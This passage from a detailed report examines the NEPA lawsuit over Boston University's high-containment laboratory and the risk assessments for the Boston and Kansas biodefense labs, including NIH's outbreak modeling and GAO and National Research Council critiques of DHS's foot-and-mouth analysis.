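The residents also pointed out that Boston University had sold the Tyngsborough site in 2008, although NIH's original criteria required a site that the university owned or leased. They said that NIH had therefore misled the public by presenting Tyngsborough as a real option. Saris saw no persuasive evidence of deceit, and NIH's study did mention the school that now occupied the land. She thought the comparison was still useful, since NIH could have refused to fund the university if a suburban site had come out better. NIH did have that legal option, but using it would have meant abandoning a finished building that it had largely paid for.

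The residents' best argument concerned public transportation. An infected worker on a crowded Boston bus could expose many more strangers than one who drove alone to Tyngsborough. The National Research Council had raised the same point in 2007 about NIH's draft, which assumed that everyone would drive to work. NIH replied that researchers had no validated way to estimate infections from transit use. It had discussed the problem qualitatively, and its figures for influenza and SARS came partly from outbreaks in cities with mass transit, such as Beijing, Singapore and Toronto. Saris called the risk "troubling" and thought NIH could have explained the gap in the science more fully. But courts do not usually require an agency to invent a method its field lacks, and both of NIH's expert panels had advised against analysis that the literature could not support.

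Saris's other reason for rejecting the point is weaker. She wrote that the pathogens most likely to spread on a train belong at BSL-3, and that greater Boston already had eleven BSL-3 laboratories, so only the BSL-4 work would bring the city a new kind of risk. But the existence of those laboratories doesn't show that any of them kept 1918 influenza or the SARS virus. Another laboratory also adds to the danger, even if the kind of danger is familiar. Saris in effect gave little weight to the pathogens most likely to spread beyond Boston.

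The residents argued that a laboratory in a crowded city would attract terrorists. NIH gave Saris a sealed threat assessment, and one of its methods ranked Boston as the most attractive target of the three sites. The consultants still concluded that the risk would be essentially the same at every site once the university had added the security measures they recommended. Saris read the assessment alone and found it adequate. Secrecy was reasonable, since a public list of a laboratory's weak points would help attackers, but it prevented the residents' side from testing the conclusion.

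### The environmental justice claim

An executive order of 1994 told federal agencies to identify and address disproportionate harm to minority and low-income communities. It gave nobody a right to sue. A federal appeals court in Washington had held, however, that judges could review an environmental justice analysis if an agency chose to put one in its NEPA study, and NIH had done so. It examined the census tracts within 10 kilometers of each site:

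| Site | Tracts with a minority share above the national average | Tracts with a poverty level above the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Boston (urban) | 51% | 53% |
| Tyngsborough (suburban) | 22% | 24% |
| Peterborough (rural) | 0% | 0% |

The residents objected that the radius included poorer neighborhoods in the city of Lowell, which had no direct connection to the Tyngsborough site, and so made the suburban site look more like Boston. Saris replied that a wide radius made NIH less likely to miss someone, and she quoted Allen's own remark that an accident would affect everyone within ten miles. Even with that radius, the sites differed greatly.

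Their stronger complaint was that NIH had counted people without considering how vulnerable they were. Poorer residents are more likely to live in crowded homes, ride buses and have illnesses that make an infection worse. The National Research Council had called the draft's lack of any discussion of susceptibility a "significant short-coming." In the final version, NIH acknowledged the differences in health and access to care, and that a release in Boston would probably affect more minority and low-income people than one at the other two sites.

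NIH nonetheless concluded that the laboratory would not harm residents disproportionately. It reasoned that a release was extremely unlikely to infect neighbors directly, and that any later infections would spread through the sick worker's family, friends and fellow commuters, who might live anywhere. Saris accepted this reasoning, which fairly describes how a contagious disease spreads. But it meant that the farther an infection could travel, the harder it became for residents to show that they bore an unfair share of the risk, and the people farther away who would share that risk were not in court.

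The residents also said NIH had never properly consulted them. They pointed out that some meetings had been in Maryland and that the draft assessment ran to more than 1,700 pages with no summary for lay readers. Saris agreed that the study was hard to read, but NIH had since added a reader's guide. Its advisory panel had held seven public meetings, four of them in Boston, and more than 50 people had spoken at a hearing in Roxbury in April 2012. NIH printed the public's comments and its replies in a 682-page appendix. Many speakers opposed the laboratory outright. NEPA required NIH to answer their objections, as it did, but not to accept them.

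Saris wrote that it might have been wiser to build in a less densely populated area, where people would have been less afraid, but that choosing the site was not her job. In 2014 a state judge likewise rejected a challenge to the supplementary review under the Massachusetts act.

### A losing bidder sues over the Kansas site

The choice of Kansas also led to a lawsuit, but from a group that wanted the laboratory for itself. In 2009 the Texas Bio- and Agro-Defense Consortium, which had offered the San Antonio site, sued in the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract and money claims against the government. It argued that DHS had chosen badly and underrated the danger of tornadoes in Kansas. The court dismissed the case that year without deciding whether Manhattan, Kansas, was a safe site. Because the consortium wanted the laboratory in Texas, it was in no position to argue that foot-and-mouth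 virus should be kept off the mainland.

### What the Boston residents got

The residents failed to keep the laboratory off Albany Street, but they forced its sponsors to move from a worst-case study of one germ at one site to an assessment of 13 pathogens at three sites. Two expert panels spent years criticizing the drafts. The suit may also have improved the building's security. In September 2013, Saris asked about the status of the measures recommended in the sealed assessment, and officials from NIH and the university swore that the measures were in place or would be before operations began.

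The study caused years of delay, and if the postponed research was as valuable as NIH believed, the delay also harmed patients. The same study in 2003 would have held up no finished building and could still have influenced the choice of site. Saris said that NIH should preferably have taken its hard look before funding any research there, but she doubted that this would have changed the result, because the calculated risk was so low. She may be right, but by 2012 NIH had strong financial reasons to find Boston acceptable, and a court reviewing the quality of a study cannot remove those reasons.

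### Whether residents could bring the case now

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made NEPA suits harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had overturned the railway's approval because the federal Surface Transportation Board had not studied enough of the oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail to include, which effects to trace and which alternatives to compare. He wrote that a flawed study justifies overturning an approval only if a better one might have led the agency to refuse the project.

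Residents could still bring a case like the one in Boston, because NEPA can cover an epidemic that starts in one city and spreads to others. Kavanaugh accepted that a project's own effects can count even when they appear far away, as when polluted water flows downstream. An escaped virus would be such an effect because it would come from the laboratory itself, unlike the drilling and refining, which were separate projects.

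Winning would be much harder. Saris had deferred to NIH on nearly every disputed point under the older case law, and a judge today would have even less room to insist on a second or third site. The residents would also have to suggest that better information might have changed NIH's decision. In October 2006, just after NIH agreed to reassess the project, its spokesperson told Miller that the agency still expected the Boston building to contain BSL-4 laboratories.

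The White House Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew the NEPA regulations that Saris applied, in April 2025, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Those rules had required agencies to explore alternatives rigorously, say what information was missing and seek out comments from the people affected. NEPA itself still requires a study of effects and alternatives, but each agency now sets most of the details. NIH's 2012 assessment was 2,700 pages long, but in 2023 Congress amended the act to limit impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, not counting appendices, and normally to two years' work.

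The environmental justice claim would probably fail at the start. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1994 order that told agencies to address environmental justice. Courts had reviewed environmental justice analyses only when agencies chose to write them, and an agency that is no longer told to write one can leave it out.

Massachusetts, by contrast, has strengthened its environmental review law. Under a 2021 state law, a project likely to damage the environment within a mile of an environmental justice neighborhood needs an impact report, and the developer must examine the burdens the neighborhood already bears. Residents of Roxbury would therefore have a stronger version of the act they used to win in 2006, as long as the project needed state permits, land or money. Kansas has no general environmental review law, so opponents of a laboratory there would have to rely mainly on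 NEPA.

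## How the risk of the Boston laboratory was calculated

The risk assessment that Saris accepted in 2013 was NIH's second attempt. NIH released the first as a draft in July 2007. Ian Bowles, the Massachusetts environment secretary, asked the National Research Council whether the draft's science was sound and credible, whether NIH had found representative worst cases, and whether any of the three sites was riskier than the others. That November the council answered no to the first two questions and wrote that the draft did not contain enough information to answer the third.

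### The 2007 draft

NIH modeled four viruses: Ebola, monkeypox, Sabia (a little-known hemorrhagic fever virus) and Rift Valley fever virus, which mosquitoes carry from livestock to people. The first three spread too poorly between people to cause a large outbreak anywhere, so the model was very unlikely to find a difference in risk between Boston and rural New Hampshire. The council's committee wanted pathogens that could cause a large outbreak, and gave plague, influenza and SARS as examples of what BSL-3 laboratories often study.

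NIH chose which diseases to model partly by consulting the public. It held three meetings to ask people which accidents worried them, and their list included Ebola and a poxvirus. NIH modeled the diseases people had named, which were frightening but not very contagious.

The modelers then made it even harder for the diseases to spread. They assumed that the first person with monkeypox would infect 8.3 percent of contacts, a figure from an 11-year record in the Congo. For everyone infected after that, they cut the rate 276-fold, to 0.03 percent, without citing a source. That rate made a long chain of infection practically impossible at any site. They also seem to have assumed that people had an average of ten contacts in workplaces and shops wherever they lived, which removed one of the main differences between a city and a small town.

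The only difference the draft reported among the sites was that Rift Valley fever would be worse in the suburbs and the country. The modelers had placed cattle at those two sites and no livestock in Boston. The committee pointed out that several large American cities have live animal markets and that NIH had apparently not checked whether Boston did. It also noticed that the draft put a mosquito's biting rate at more than 260 bites a minute. NIH had run each scenario 200 times but had not tested how changing the assumptions would affect the results.

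Committee members could not discuss these problems with the scientists who had done the work. NIH's lawyers decided that the environmental review process barred the scientists from answering questions at the committee's open meeting, so NIH answered in writing.

The committee thought the risk might well be low at all three sites, but it rejected the draft because NIH had not shown this. It also objected that calling the risk "negligible" without better evidence could look dismissive of residents' concerns.

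### Four years of review

NIH started again in early 2008 by appointing a Blue Ribbon Panel of 16 specialists in fields such as epidemiology, risk assessment, bioethics and biosafety. It hired Tetra Tech, an environmental consulting firm, which brought in modelers from the University of Utah. NIH also asked the National Research Council's committee to keep reviewing the work. According to Saris, the panel met nine times over four years and held 25 teleconferences.

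The National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2011) recounts that the committee found the plans suitable in April 2010 but, after seeing sample results that September, could not endorse them as scientifically and technically sound. In December 2011 it reviewed a draft that NIH described as 90 percent complete, called it a substantial improvement, and said it was "closer to reaching its goal" of being sound. The committee added that NIH needed no further advice from it, and this was its last letter. Its endorsement therefore applies to a draft that NIH revised for another seven months.

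In the same letter, the committee disputed several of the numbers. It thought that unreported needlesticks might be much more common than NIH assumed, because workers sometimes hide accidents for fear of punishment or stigma. It did not believe the assumed failure rates for powered respirators. It questioned the estimated frequency of a destructive earthquake, citing the magnitude 5.8 earthquake that had just struck Virginia, and asked NIH to test a higher one. It also asked why NIH had not modeled a worker carrying a pathogen out on a contaminated object, which had caused significant problems at real laboratories. In the final version, NIH kept the same frequency ranges for undetected needlesticks and for the earthquake.

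The Blue Ribbon Panel called the study the most scientifically sound and rigorous one possible at the time. But the panel had helped choose the study's questions, pathogens and methods, so it was partly judging its own work.

### Pathogens, accidents and frequencies

The final assessment is so long that most readers probably relied on the 17-page summary, NIH's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment for the Boston University NEIDL Reader's Guide* (2012).

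This time NIH studied 13 pathogens. Seven were BSL-3 agents: those that cause anthrax, tularemia, plague, SARS and Rift Valley fever, plus 1918 influenza virus and Andes virus, a hantavirus. The six BSL-4 agents were the Ebola, Marburg, Lassa, Junin, Nipah and tick-borne encephalitis viruses. NIH chose agents that the laboratory expected to study, that worried the public and the courts, or that represented the range of BSL-3 and BSL-4 work.

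The consultants then listed more than 300 things that could go wrong and sorted them into 34 types, from animal bites to power failures. They analyzed five scenarios in detail:

- A needle pricks a worker.
- A tube breaks in a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples at high speed, and releases a mist.
- An earthquake destroys the building and releases everything in it.
- An aircraft crashes into the building.
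- Someone attacks the laboratory or misuses its pathogens.

Each scenario was supposed to be at least as risky as the similar events it represented. The earthquake scenario, for instance, also represented hurricanes. NIH analyzed transport accidents in a separate chapter and expected such an accident to break open a package of pathogens less than once in a million years.

Next the consultants estimated how often each event would happen, mostly in bands that each covered a hundredfold range: once in 1 to 100 years, once in 100 to 10,000 years, or once in 10,000 to 1 million years.

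Needlesticks and near misses typically happen at least once a year in high-containment laboratories, according to NIH. A worker who reports one can go into isolation before infecting anybody, so the danger to the public comes from an accident that nobody notices or reports. NIH estimated that such an accident would happen once in 100 to 10,000 years. If most of the yearly incidents are punctures rather than near misses, NIH was assuming that workers notice and report at least 99 percent of them, an assumption the council's committee doubted.

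NIH expected an unnoticed centrifuge accident once every 1 to 100 years. Workers at BSL-4 would be protected by their suits. At BSL-3, one to four workers might inhale up to nine units of a pathogen (a unit is a single bacterium or virus particle, or a small clump). If a respirator failed at the same time, which NIH expected once every 100 to 10,000 years, a worker could inhale up to 900 units.

The estimated exposures from the earthquake were tiny. The fence keeps the public about 100 feet from the building. Someone standing at the fence would inhale, on average, no more than one unit of Rift Valley fever virus and far less of any other pathogen. Exposures would be this low because the laboratory would hold only small stocks and the open air would dilute whatever escaped. The estimate is therefore valid only while the stocks stay small.

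### From exposure to infection

A dose-response curve gives the chance that a given dose will infect someone. Suppose, for illustration, that each inhaled unit has a 1 percent chance of starting an infection, and that a worker inhales nine units through a working respirator but 900 if it fails. The worker's chance of infection is about 9 percent with the working respirator (1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.09), but infection is almost certain if it fails. How often respirators fail therefore matters a great deal.

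Scientists cannot ethically infect people with these pathogens to measure the real dose-response curves, so NIH used published animal and human data and consulted six experts by the Delphi method. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, sees the group's anonymous answers and may then revise, and the rounds continue until the group moves toward agreement. NIH reported that the experts' curves were fairly similar to the published ones. This similarity is only mildly reassuring, because the experts presumably knew the same publications. The expected centrifuge exposures also fell at the low end of the curves, where the uncertainty is greatest.

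The 2011 draft risk assessment contained a figure of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁷, which the National Research Council cited as an example of false precision. A number that small has no practical meaning, because the chance that the model is wrong is far larger.

NIH assumed that every unnoticed needlestick would infect the worker, rather than using the curves. This overstates the risk, which partly offsets an assumed needlestick frequency that may be too low. NIH thought that only Rift Valley fever virus had a reasonable chance of infecting a worker over the building's expected 50 years.

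### From one case to an outbreak

Since direct exposure of the public was so unlikely, almost all the calculated public risk came from the possibility that a worker would go home infected without knowing it. NIH treated four of the 13 pathogens, including those that cause anthrax and tularemia, as not spreading between people. Four others probably spread between people, but rarely, and NIH had too little data to model them. It used a quantitative model for plague, SARS, 1918 influenza and Ebola, and treated Marburg as equivalent to Ebola.

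The modelers used a branching process, which starts with one infected person and draws at random how many others that person infects. It then does the same for each new case until the chain dies out or grows past a chosen size. After many runs, the share of runs that reach 100 cases, for example, is an estimate of the chance of an outbreak at least that large.

In a simple version, each case has a three-in-four chance of infecting two people and a one-in-four chance of infecting nobody. The average is 1.5 new infections, so the outbreak tends to grow. But it can still die out by luck. Let *q* be the probability that this happens. Either the first person infects nobody, or the first person infects two people and both of their chains die out:

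*q* = 1/4 + (3/4)*q*²

The relevant solution is *q* = 1/3. One chain in three dies out, and the other two keep growing until something stops them.

If one case in ten infects 15 people and the other nine infect nobody, the average is still 1.5, but the equation becomes *q* = 0.9 + 0.1*q*¹⁵, and about 94 percent of chains die out. To predict what follows a single escape, the model therefore needs a measure of how evenly people spread the disease, as well as the average number of new infections.

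Modelers describe that evenness with a parameter called *k*, which is small when a few people cause most of the infections. *Detailed parameters of the branching process model* (2024), part of a separate study, uses values from 0.5 to 2.0 for influenza and cites estimates between 0.006 and 0.17 for SARS. SARS is thus closer to the second example. A worker infected with SARS would often pass it to nobody, but a chain of infections that survived could grow quickly.

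NIH also found that influenza was more likely to cause a large outbreak than the other pathogens. It estimated that a needlestick with plague would lead to at least one further infection once every 100 to 10,000 years, and to an outbreak of ten cases once every 10,000 to 1 million years. Its estimates for SARS and Ebola were similar. The SARS figures came from real outbreaks, so they presumably reflect the quarantines that helped to end them. An influenza outbreak of more than 1,000 cases was about as likely as a plague outbreak of ten.

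The highest category in the Reader's Guide is "more than 1,000 cases," which includes both an outbreak of 1,001 people and a pandemic. If one in ten influenza outbreaks in this category became a pandemic that killed a million people, NIH's frequencies would imply an average of 0.1 to 10 deaths a year, almost all from an event that would probably never happen. The one-in-ten share and the death toll are invented, but they show why a very small probability does not by itself make a risk small.

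### The chance over 50 years

NIH mostly gave its results as average intervals between events. If an event happens on average once in *T* years, the chance that it happens at least once in 50 years is:

1 − (1 − 1/*T*)⁵⁰

According to Saris, the full assessment estimated that a member of the public would be infected with 1918 influenza, the most likely secondary infection, once every 550 to 16,000 years. The formula therefore gives a chance of 8.7 percent (*T* = 550) to 0.3 percent (*T* = 16,000) that the laboratory would infect at least one member of the public with 1918 influenza during its lifetime.

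The same conversion works for the other results:

| Event | Average interval in years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| An unnoticed needlestick infects a worker | 100 to 10,000 | 40% to 0.5% |
| 1918 influenza spreads to at least one member of the public | 550 to 16,000 | 8.7% to 0.3% |
| 1918 influenza causes more than 1,000 cases | 10,000 to 1 million | 0.5% to 0.005% |
| An earthquake destroys the building and releases its pathogens | 10,000 to 1 million | 0.5% to 0.005% |
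| That earthquake infects a member of the public with Rift Valley fever | About 100,000 | 0.05% |
| That earthquake infects a member of the public with Ebola | About 6 million | 0.0008% |

In its conclusions, NIH described the risk to the public as "extremely low, or beyond reasonably foreseeable," except for secondary infections with 1918 influenza and SARS. It wrote that such infections might occur over 500 to 5,000 years of operation, "far beyond the facility lifetime of 50 years." Saris quoted the first phrase without the exception, but then gave the intervals for those two diseases.

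An infection expected once in 500 to 5,000 years has about a 1 to 10 percent chance of happening over 50 years. The interval is an average, and the infection is as likely in the first year as in the last. NIH itself noted earlier in the guide that a once-in-100-years event could happen next year. Yet the phrase "far beyond the facility lifetime" makes it sound as if the infection would come long after the laboratory had closed. NIH was right that an infection is unlikely at those odds, but few residents would have guessed from that phrase that the chance might be as high as one in ten.

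The result also depends heavily on the disputed needlestick estimate. NIH assumed that an unnoticed needlestick always infects the worker, and a person with influenza usually infects somebody, so the frequency of public infection is roughly proportional to that of unnoticed needlesticks. If these happened ten times as often as NIH assumed, the interval would shrink to between 55 and 1,600 years, and the chance over 50 years would rise to between 3 and 60 percent. The council's committee wrote that the true frequency might be "much higher," but did not propose a factor of ten.

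NIH also declined to add up the risks of different types of accident. It did not analyze centrifuge accidents separately because it said they posed a similar danger to the public as needlesticks. But two similar risks together are about twice as large as one, and for influenza, doubling the frequency would raise the range to between about 0.6 and 17 percent.

The residents had asked for the total risk. NIH answered that the sum of a few selected scenarios would be misleading, and that the needlestick and earthquake figures were already reasonable approximations of the total public risk. Nobody can list every possible accident, but NIH could have published a partial sum and labeled it as one.

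### What a clean safety record can show

The best evidence on how often workers in high-containment laboratories become infected came from two surveys by Karl Johnson, which Saris described. Johnson found no infections in 700,000 worker-hours at five BSL-4 facilities between 1970 and 2009. At three BSL-3 laboratories run by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, he found one infection with symptoms and four without in 3.2 million worker-hours between 1982 and 2003.

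The risk of infection can be above zero even when no infections have been recorded, and statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how large it could be. If infections occur independently at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* hours without an infection, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

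For BSL-4, the limit is 3 divided by 700,000, or about one infection per 233,000 hours. A BSL-4 suite that logged 20,000 worker-hours a year would reach a million hours in 50 years, and the clean record is statistically compatible with as many as four infections over that time. The true number may well be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that.

The infection record can't even show that BSL-4 is safer than BSL-3. Johnson's BSL-3 laboratories had one infection per 640,000 hours, counting those without symptoms. At that rate, we would expect about 1.1 infections in 700,000 hours, with about a one in three chance of none. The sealed suits and other engineering features are still good reasons to think BSL-4 is safer.

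In 2007, the National Research Council warned NIH against describing the chance of infection in a BSL-4 laboratory as "so low as to be essentially zero," as the first draft had done. The council's committee suggested that NIH instead write "less than one in X operating hours," which is the form that the rule of three gives.

The BSL-3 survey is also weak because Johnson looked at only three of the hundreds of BSL-3 laboratories in the United States, and all three were run by the institute that was paying for the Boston building. His sample did not include the tularemia infections at Boston University in 2004. But his figures count infections of workers, and a worker who reports an accident and goes into isolation may infect nobody, so the rate for the public should be lower.

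### Why the three sites came out alike

To compare the sites, the modelers built an artificial population for the zip code around each one and simulated a spring weekday. They counted how many people each resident spent at least ten minutes with. The average was 44.0 in Boston, 37.6 in suburban Tyngsborough and 20.8 in rural Peterborough.

Peterborough's residents have fewer contacts, but this did not make the calculated risk there far lower, because many people commute to and from the two smaller towns. NIH therefore expected many of the infections to occur among people who lived elsewhere, to whom the small-town contact rates did not apply. If 60 percent of the infections after an escape in Peterborough occurred among nonresidents, halving the residents' contacts would reduce the total by only 20 percent, because it would affect only the other 40 percent.

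For the same reason, NIH did not find that people near the Boston building had a higher risk of secondary infection than people farther away. This complicates the claim that the neighbors alone should decide. In the two smaller towns, nonresidents would bear an even larger share of the risk.

NIH acknowledged that the risk was slightly greater in Boston because residents had more contacts with other people, a Rift Valley fever release after an earthquake would reach more people, and Logan Airport made an aircraft crash more likely. But Boston also had many more emergency workers, a hospital with isolation rooms next door, and fewer of the wild animals in which an escaped pathogen could become established.

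NIH called the difference between the sites minimal, partly because their ranges of estimates overlapped, but this is a weak reason. The influenza range runs from 550 to 16,000 years, a factor of 29, so even a site twice as dangerous as another would have an overlapping range. Much of the uncertainty is also the same at every site. For example, nobody knows exactly how often workers overlook a needlestick, but the rate would be the same in Boston and Peterborough. The comparison between sites may therefore be more reliable than the estimate for any one of them. Commuting is a better reason to think the difference was small.

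The residents thought the model understated the difference. Boston has more than 30 zip codes, and people constantly meet others from outside their own. A ten-minute minimum also leaves out brief encounters on a crowded sidewalk or a short bus ride. Both choices would tend to undercount contacts in Boston. Brief encounters matter mainly for diseases that spread easily through the air, such as influenza, which dominated the calculated public risk.

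### Deliberate release and other gaps

The frequencies exclude deliberate release. NIH followed Department of Energy guidance, which treats the likelihood of an attack as unknowable. The consultants examined 11 kinds of attack in the sealed threat assessment, and NIH published only an overview of it.

NIH compared the consequences of an attack with those of the earthquake. The earthquake could serve as an upper limit for a bomb, which would release less than a total collapse of the building, but not for theft. NIH described a terrorist who takes a pathogen out of the laboratory and sprays it over a crowd with fans and a nebulizer, a device that turns liquid into a fine mist. It acknowledged that this could expose many people to high doses, whereas the earthquake would give the nearest bystander one unit at most. NIH declined to estimate the harm because the terrorist could choose any target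 and the result would be speculative.

The consultants considered insiders a greater threat than outsiders, and the FBI had attributed the anthrax letters, which helped to bring about the Boston laboratory, to an insider. NIH did not estimate the risk of this kind of deliberate release. Any estimate would have been a guess, but the low figures for accidents do not cover that risk.

NIH also left out combinations of events, such as a theft during the confusion after an earthquake, because it considered them too unlikely. It found that five of the pathogens might become established in local animals, insects or soil, but it had no data to estimate whether people would later catch them.

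The assessment covered 13 known pathogens in small quantities, but a laboratory for emerging diseases will take on new ones. In 2011 the National Research Council recommended that NIH or Boston University review the assessment periodically as new pathogens arrived. When NIH chose the 13, nobody knew of the virus that causes COVID-19, which became the laboratory's main subject in 2020.

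## How the risk of the Kansas laboratory was calculated

For the Kansas laboratory, DHS had to estimate how often foot-and-mouth virus would escape, how many herds it would reach and what that would cost. The virus rarely infects people, but nearly every animal exposed to it falls ill, and ten virus particles may be enough. Adult cattle usually recover, but they take months to regain weight, and dairy cows seldom give as much milk as before.

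DHS published estimates in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The last two differed by a factor of about a thousand, and reviewers rejected both.

### Plum Island and the move to the mainland

American scientists have studied the live virus since 1954 on Plum Island, nearly two miles off Long Island. According to the introduction to the 2010 review, published by the National Academies Press, the island was chosen because no livestock lived there outside the laboratory and people could reach it only by ferry or helicopter. Containment technology was poor in the 1950s, so the water served as an extra barrier.

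By 1983 the buildings on Plum Island were obsolete. That year a committee urged USDA to build a highly secure mainland laboratory as soon as possible, according to the National Research Council's *Meeting Critical Laboratory Needs for Animal Agriculture* (2012). The committee suggested keeping Plum Island for experiments on large animals, because the law kept foot-and-mouth virus off the mainland. In 1994 a USDA task force estimated that repairs and upgrades would cost $80 million to $100 million. One of its options was to move everything except foot-and-mouth work off the island. DHS later chose to put all the work in one mainland building.

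That building would stand on the Kansas State University campus in Manhattan, next to the veterinary college. DHS counted 20 to 50 livestock per square kilometer within 10 kilometers of the site, or roughly 6,000 to 16,000 animals. DHS also planned to work with more animals than Plum Island, which could handle a little over 100. The new laboratory would have space for 166 large cattle in DHS trials and another 50 to 60 for USDA research.

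The new building would have better containment, though. Plum Island filtered its exhaust air only once, and its large-animal rooms did not meet the BSL-3Ag standard, which the government wrote after they were built. DHS had to show that the better containment would make up for moving the laboratory from an island to an area surrounded by cattle.

### GAO's criticism in 2009

Congress barred DHS from spending its 2009 construction money on the mainland until DHS had assessed the risk and GAO had reviewed the assessment. DHS offered the environmental impact statement it had used to choose the site. GAO's *Biological Research* (2009) concluded that this evidence did not support the claim that foot-and-mouth work would be as safe on the mainland as on Plum Island.

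DHS had analyzed seven accidents that could release the virus. For each, it multiplied the amount of virus present by the fraction the accident affected, the fraction that became airborne, the fraction small enough to breathe in and the fraction that left the building. In the spill scenario, someone drops a container holding 100 milliliters of fluid with 100 million virus particles per milliliter, or ten billion in all. DHS assumed that one in 10,000 would become airborne, which gives a million airborne particles.

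GAO doubted both the virus concentration and the airborne fraction used in the calculation. Danish scientists who grow the virus told GAO that they typically get one billion to ten billion particles per milliliter, which would make the release 10 to 100 times larger. The airborne fraction came from measurements made after the 2001 anthrax letters, and a dry powder in an envelope behaves differently from a spilled liquid. DHS answered that its formula for liquids gave a smaller fraction, about eight in a million. It had also assumed that no virus would die in the air, which overstates the danger. Some errors therefore understated the danger and others overstated it, and GAO did not calculate their net effect.

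DHS used a Gaussian plume model to estimate how far the virus would drift. It assumes a steady wind in one direction and a cloud that spreads around its center line in a bell curve. Engineers use it for radioactive releases from nuclear plants, at distances of up to 10 kilometers. GAO preferred a Danish model that follows separate puffs of virus through changing winds, accounts for the virus dying off, and is usable at distances of up to about 1,000 kilometers. A Johns Hopkins University group, one of the expert groups DHS had hired, thought a Gaussian model was suitable for a general risk assessment but not for predicting the effects of a particular release.

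The model estimated 161,000 particles per cubic meter of air 50 meters from the spill in both Kansas and Plum Island. At 10 kilometers, it estimated 12 in Kansas and 30 at Plum Island, so the island looked slightly worse by this measure. DHS concluded that the sites differed little. But these estimates don't account for whether any animals are there to breathe in the particles.

DHS had a separate study in which the Biodefense Knowledge Center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had simulated 16,800 epidemics around the six candidate sites. The simulations started with infected farms rather than the accidents in the impact statement, so nobody had connected the chance of a spill with the size of an outbreak.

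In July 2008, before DHS chose Kansas, the center proposed a fuller analysis with better weather data and farm locations. DHS told GAO in May 2009 that the analysis would have had little value, given the lack of precise data on where the livestock were. That is hard to reconcile with its defense two months later of the center's county-level data as accurate enough.

### The department's reply

DHS objected, fairly, that the GAO report criticized the methods without showing that better ones would change the result. GAO replied that Congress had not asked it for an alternative analysis, and that it had gone further than required by naming a better model and better data.

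DHS also complained that GAO had examined whether the work could be done "as safely" on the mainland as on Plum Island, when Congress had asked whether it could be done "safely" on the mainland. DHS accepted that the water around the island gave extra protection, but it considered a release extremely unlikely with modern containment and preferred Kansas on its original selection criteria.

GAO's wording was more useful for choosing a site. No laboratory has zero risk, so whether Kansas was "safe" depended on how much risk people were willing to accept, and for what benefit. GAO said that if DHS ranked other advantages above a further reduction in risk, the department should state and justify that judgment.

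DHS argued that mainland work was safe by citing foreign foot-and-mouth laboratories and five American BSL-4 laboratories in populated areas, which had never exposed the public to a pathogen. GAO pointed out that the BSL-4 laboratories worked with human pathogens, while foot-and-mouth researchers have close contact with large infected animals. Canada's laboratory in Winnipeg was a closer comparison, but it handled only two large animals in its foot-and-mouth work and was downtown, with no livestock nearby. The Danish and German laboratories that GAO visited were on islands, and foot-and-mouth virus had escaped from Britain's mainland site at Pirbright in 2007.

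DHS did not intend to reopen the site selection, dvm360 reported.

### Congress withholds the construction money

The 2010 appropriations act again blocked construction until DHS submitted a risk assessment specific to the Manhattan site, together with the National Research Council's review of it. The assessment had to trace how a laboratory spill could infect the surrounding herds and cause economic damage, the connection that GAO had found missing. DHS also had to explain how the government would issue the permit for live virus and how it would plan for emergencies with city, regional and state officials. DHS could spend construction money 30 days after meeting the last of these conditions.

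After the National Research Council criticized the first assessment, Congress set further conditions in the 2011 act, which the council reprinted. DHS had to finish half of the design and calculate the risk of foot-and-mouth disease over the laboratory's expected 50-year life. The new assessment also had to cover the most dangerous BSL-4 pathogens the laboratory was expected to hold and describe how DHS would significantly reduce the risks. The council would then review it.

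Neither act required a favorable review, so Congress could still pay for the building after a damning one. The council's committees could judge only whether DHS had calculated the risk properly. They could not make their own estimate or assess whether Manhattan was the right place.

### The 2010 assessment

DHS at first planned to study little besides the airborne spread of foot-and-mouth virus. The council's first committee persuaded it to consider more pathogens and other ways out of the building, such as wastewater, solid waste and contaminated objects, which recent escapes elsewhere had shown to be major routes. A conference abstract by Bieringer and colleagues outlines the method, which combined an evaluation of the building's engineering with estimates of the virus released and data on the local climate.

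The two most dangerous routes were virus leaving on an object, such as a boot or a piece of equipment, and virus leaving in the airways of a worker who had not worn respiratory protection. Foot-and-mouth virus can survive in a person's nose or lungs without causing illness. Workers leaving such laboratories therefore shower, clear their throats and blow their noses, and usually quarantine for five to seven days.

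According to the National Research Council's summary of its 2010 review, the DHS figures implied a nearly 70 percent chance that a release would cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years. DHS put the economic damage at $9 billion to $50 billion.

If the risk is the same every year, a 70 percent chance over 50 years means a chance of 1 − 0.3^(1/50), or about 2.4 percent (one in 42), in any one year. Multiplying this by the estimated damage gives an expected loss of roughly $220 million to $1.2 billion a year. The upper figure is more than the whole laboratory cost, which DHS later put at $1.14 billion.

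DHS nevertheless described the risk of an escape as very low compared with the risk of the virus arriving from abroad. The committee found no evidence for that comparison. Such evidence would have mattered a great deal, because a laboratory that helps stop natural outbreaks could be worth having even if it occasionally caused one.

The committee accepted several of the other conclusions, agreeing that human error was the most likely cause of a release, that the virus would most likely leave on a contaminated object, and that cattle near the site were in more danger than herds far downwind. GAO's long argument about plume models was therefore probably about a lesser danger, but its complaint that DHS had not modeled the spread from farm to farm remained valid.

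The committee's main criticisms were these:

- **Cleaning:** DHS left out the risks of the daily cleaning of large-animal rooms.
- **Surroundings:** It ignored the university's veterinary clinics and football stadium, and the movement of staff between campus buildings.
- **Calculations:** It made errors in modeling the drift of the virus, the effect of tornadoes and the spread of disease.
- **Detection:** It relied on catching an outbreak early but did not explain how the laboratory would notice a release.
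- **Response:** It did not show that federal, state and local authorities could control an outbreak.
- **BSL-4 work:** Its assessment of deadly human pathogens in large animals was inadequate.

The clinics and the stadium matter because a contaminated person or object could come into contact with livestock, or people who keep livestock, soon after leaving the laboratory.

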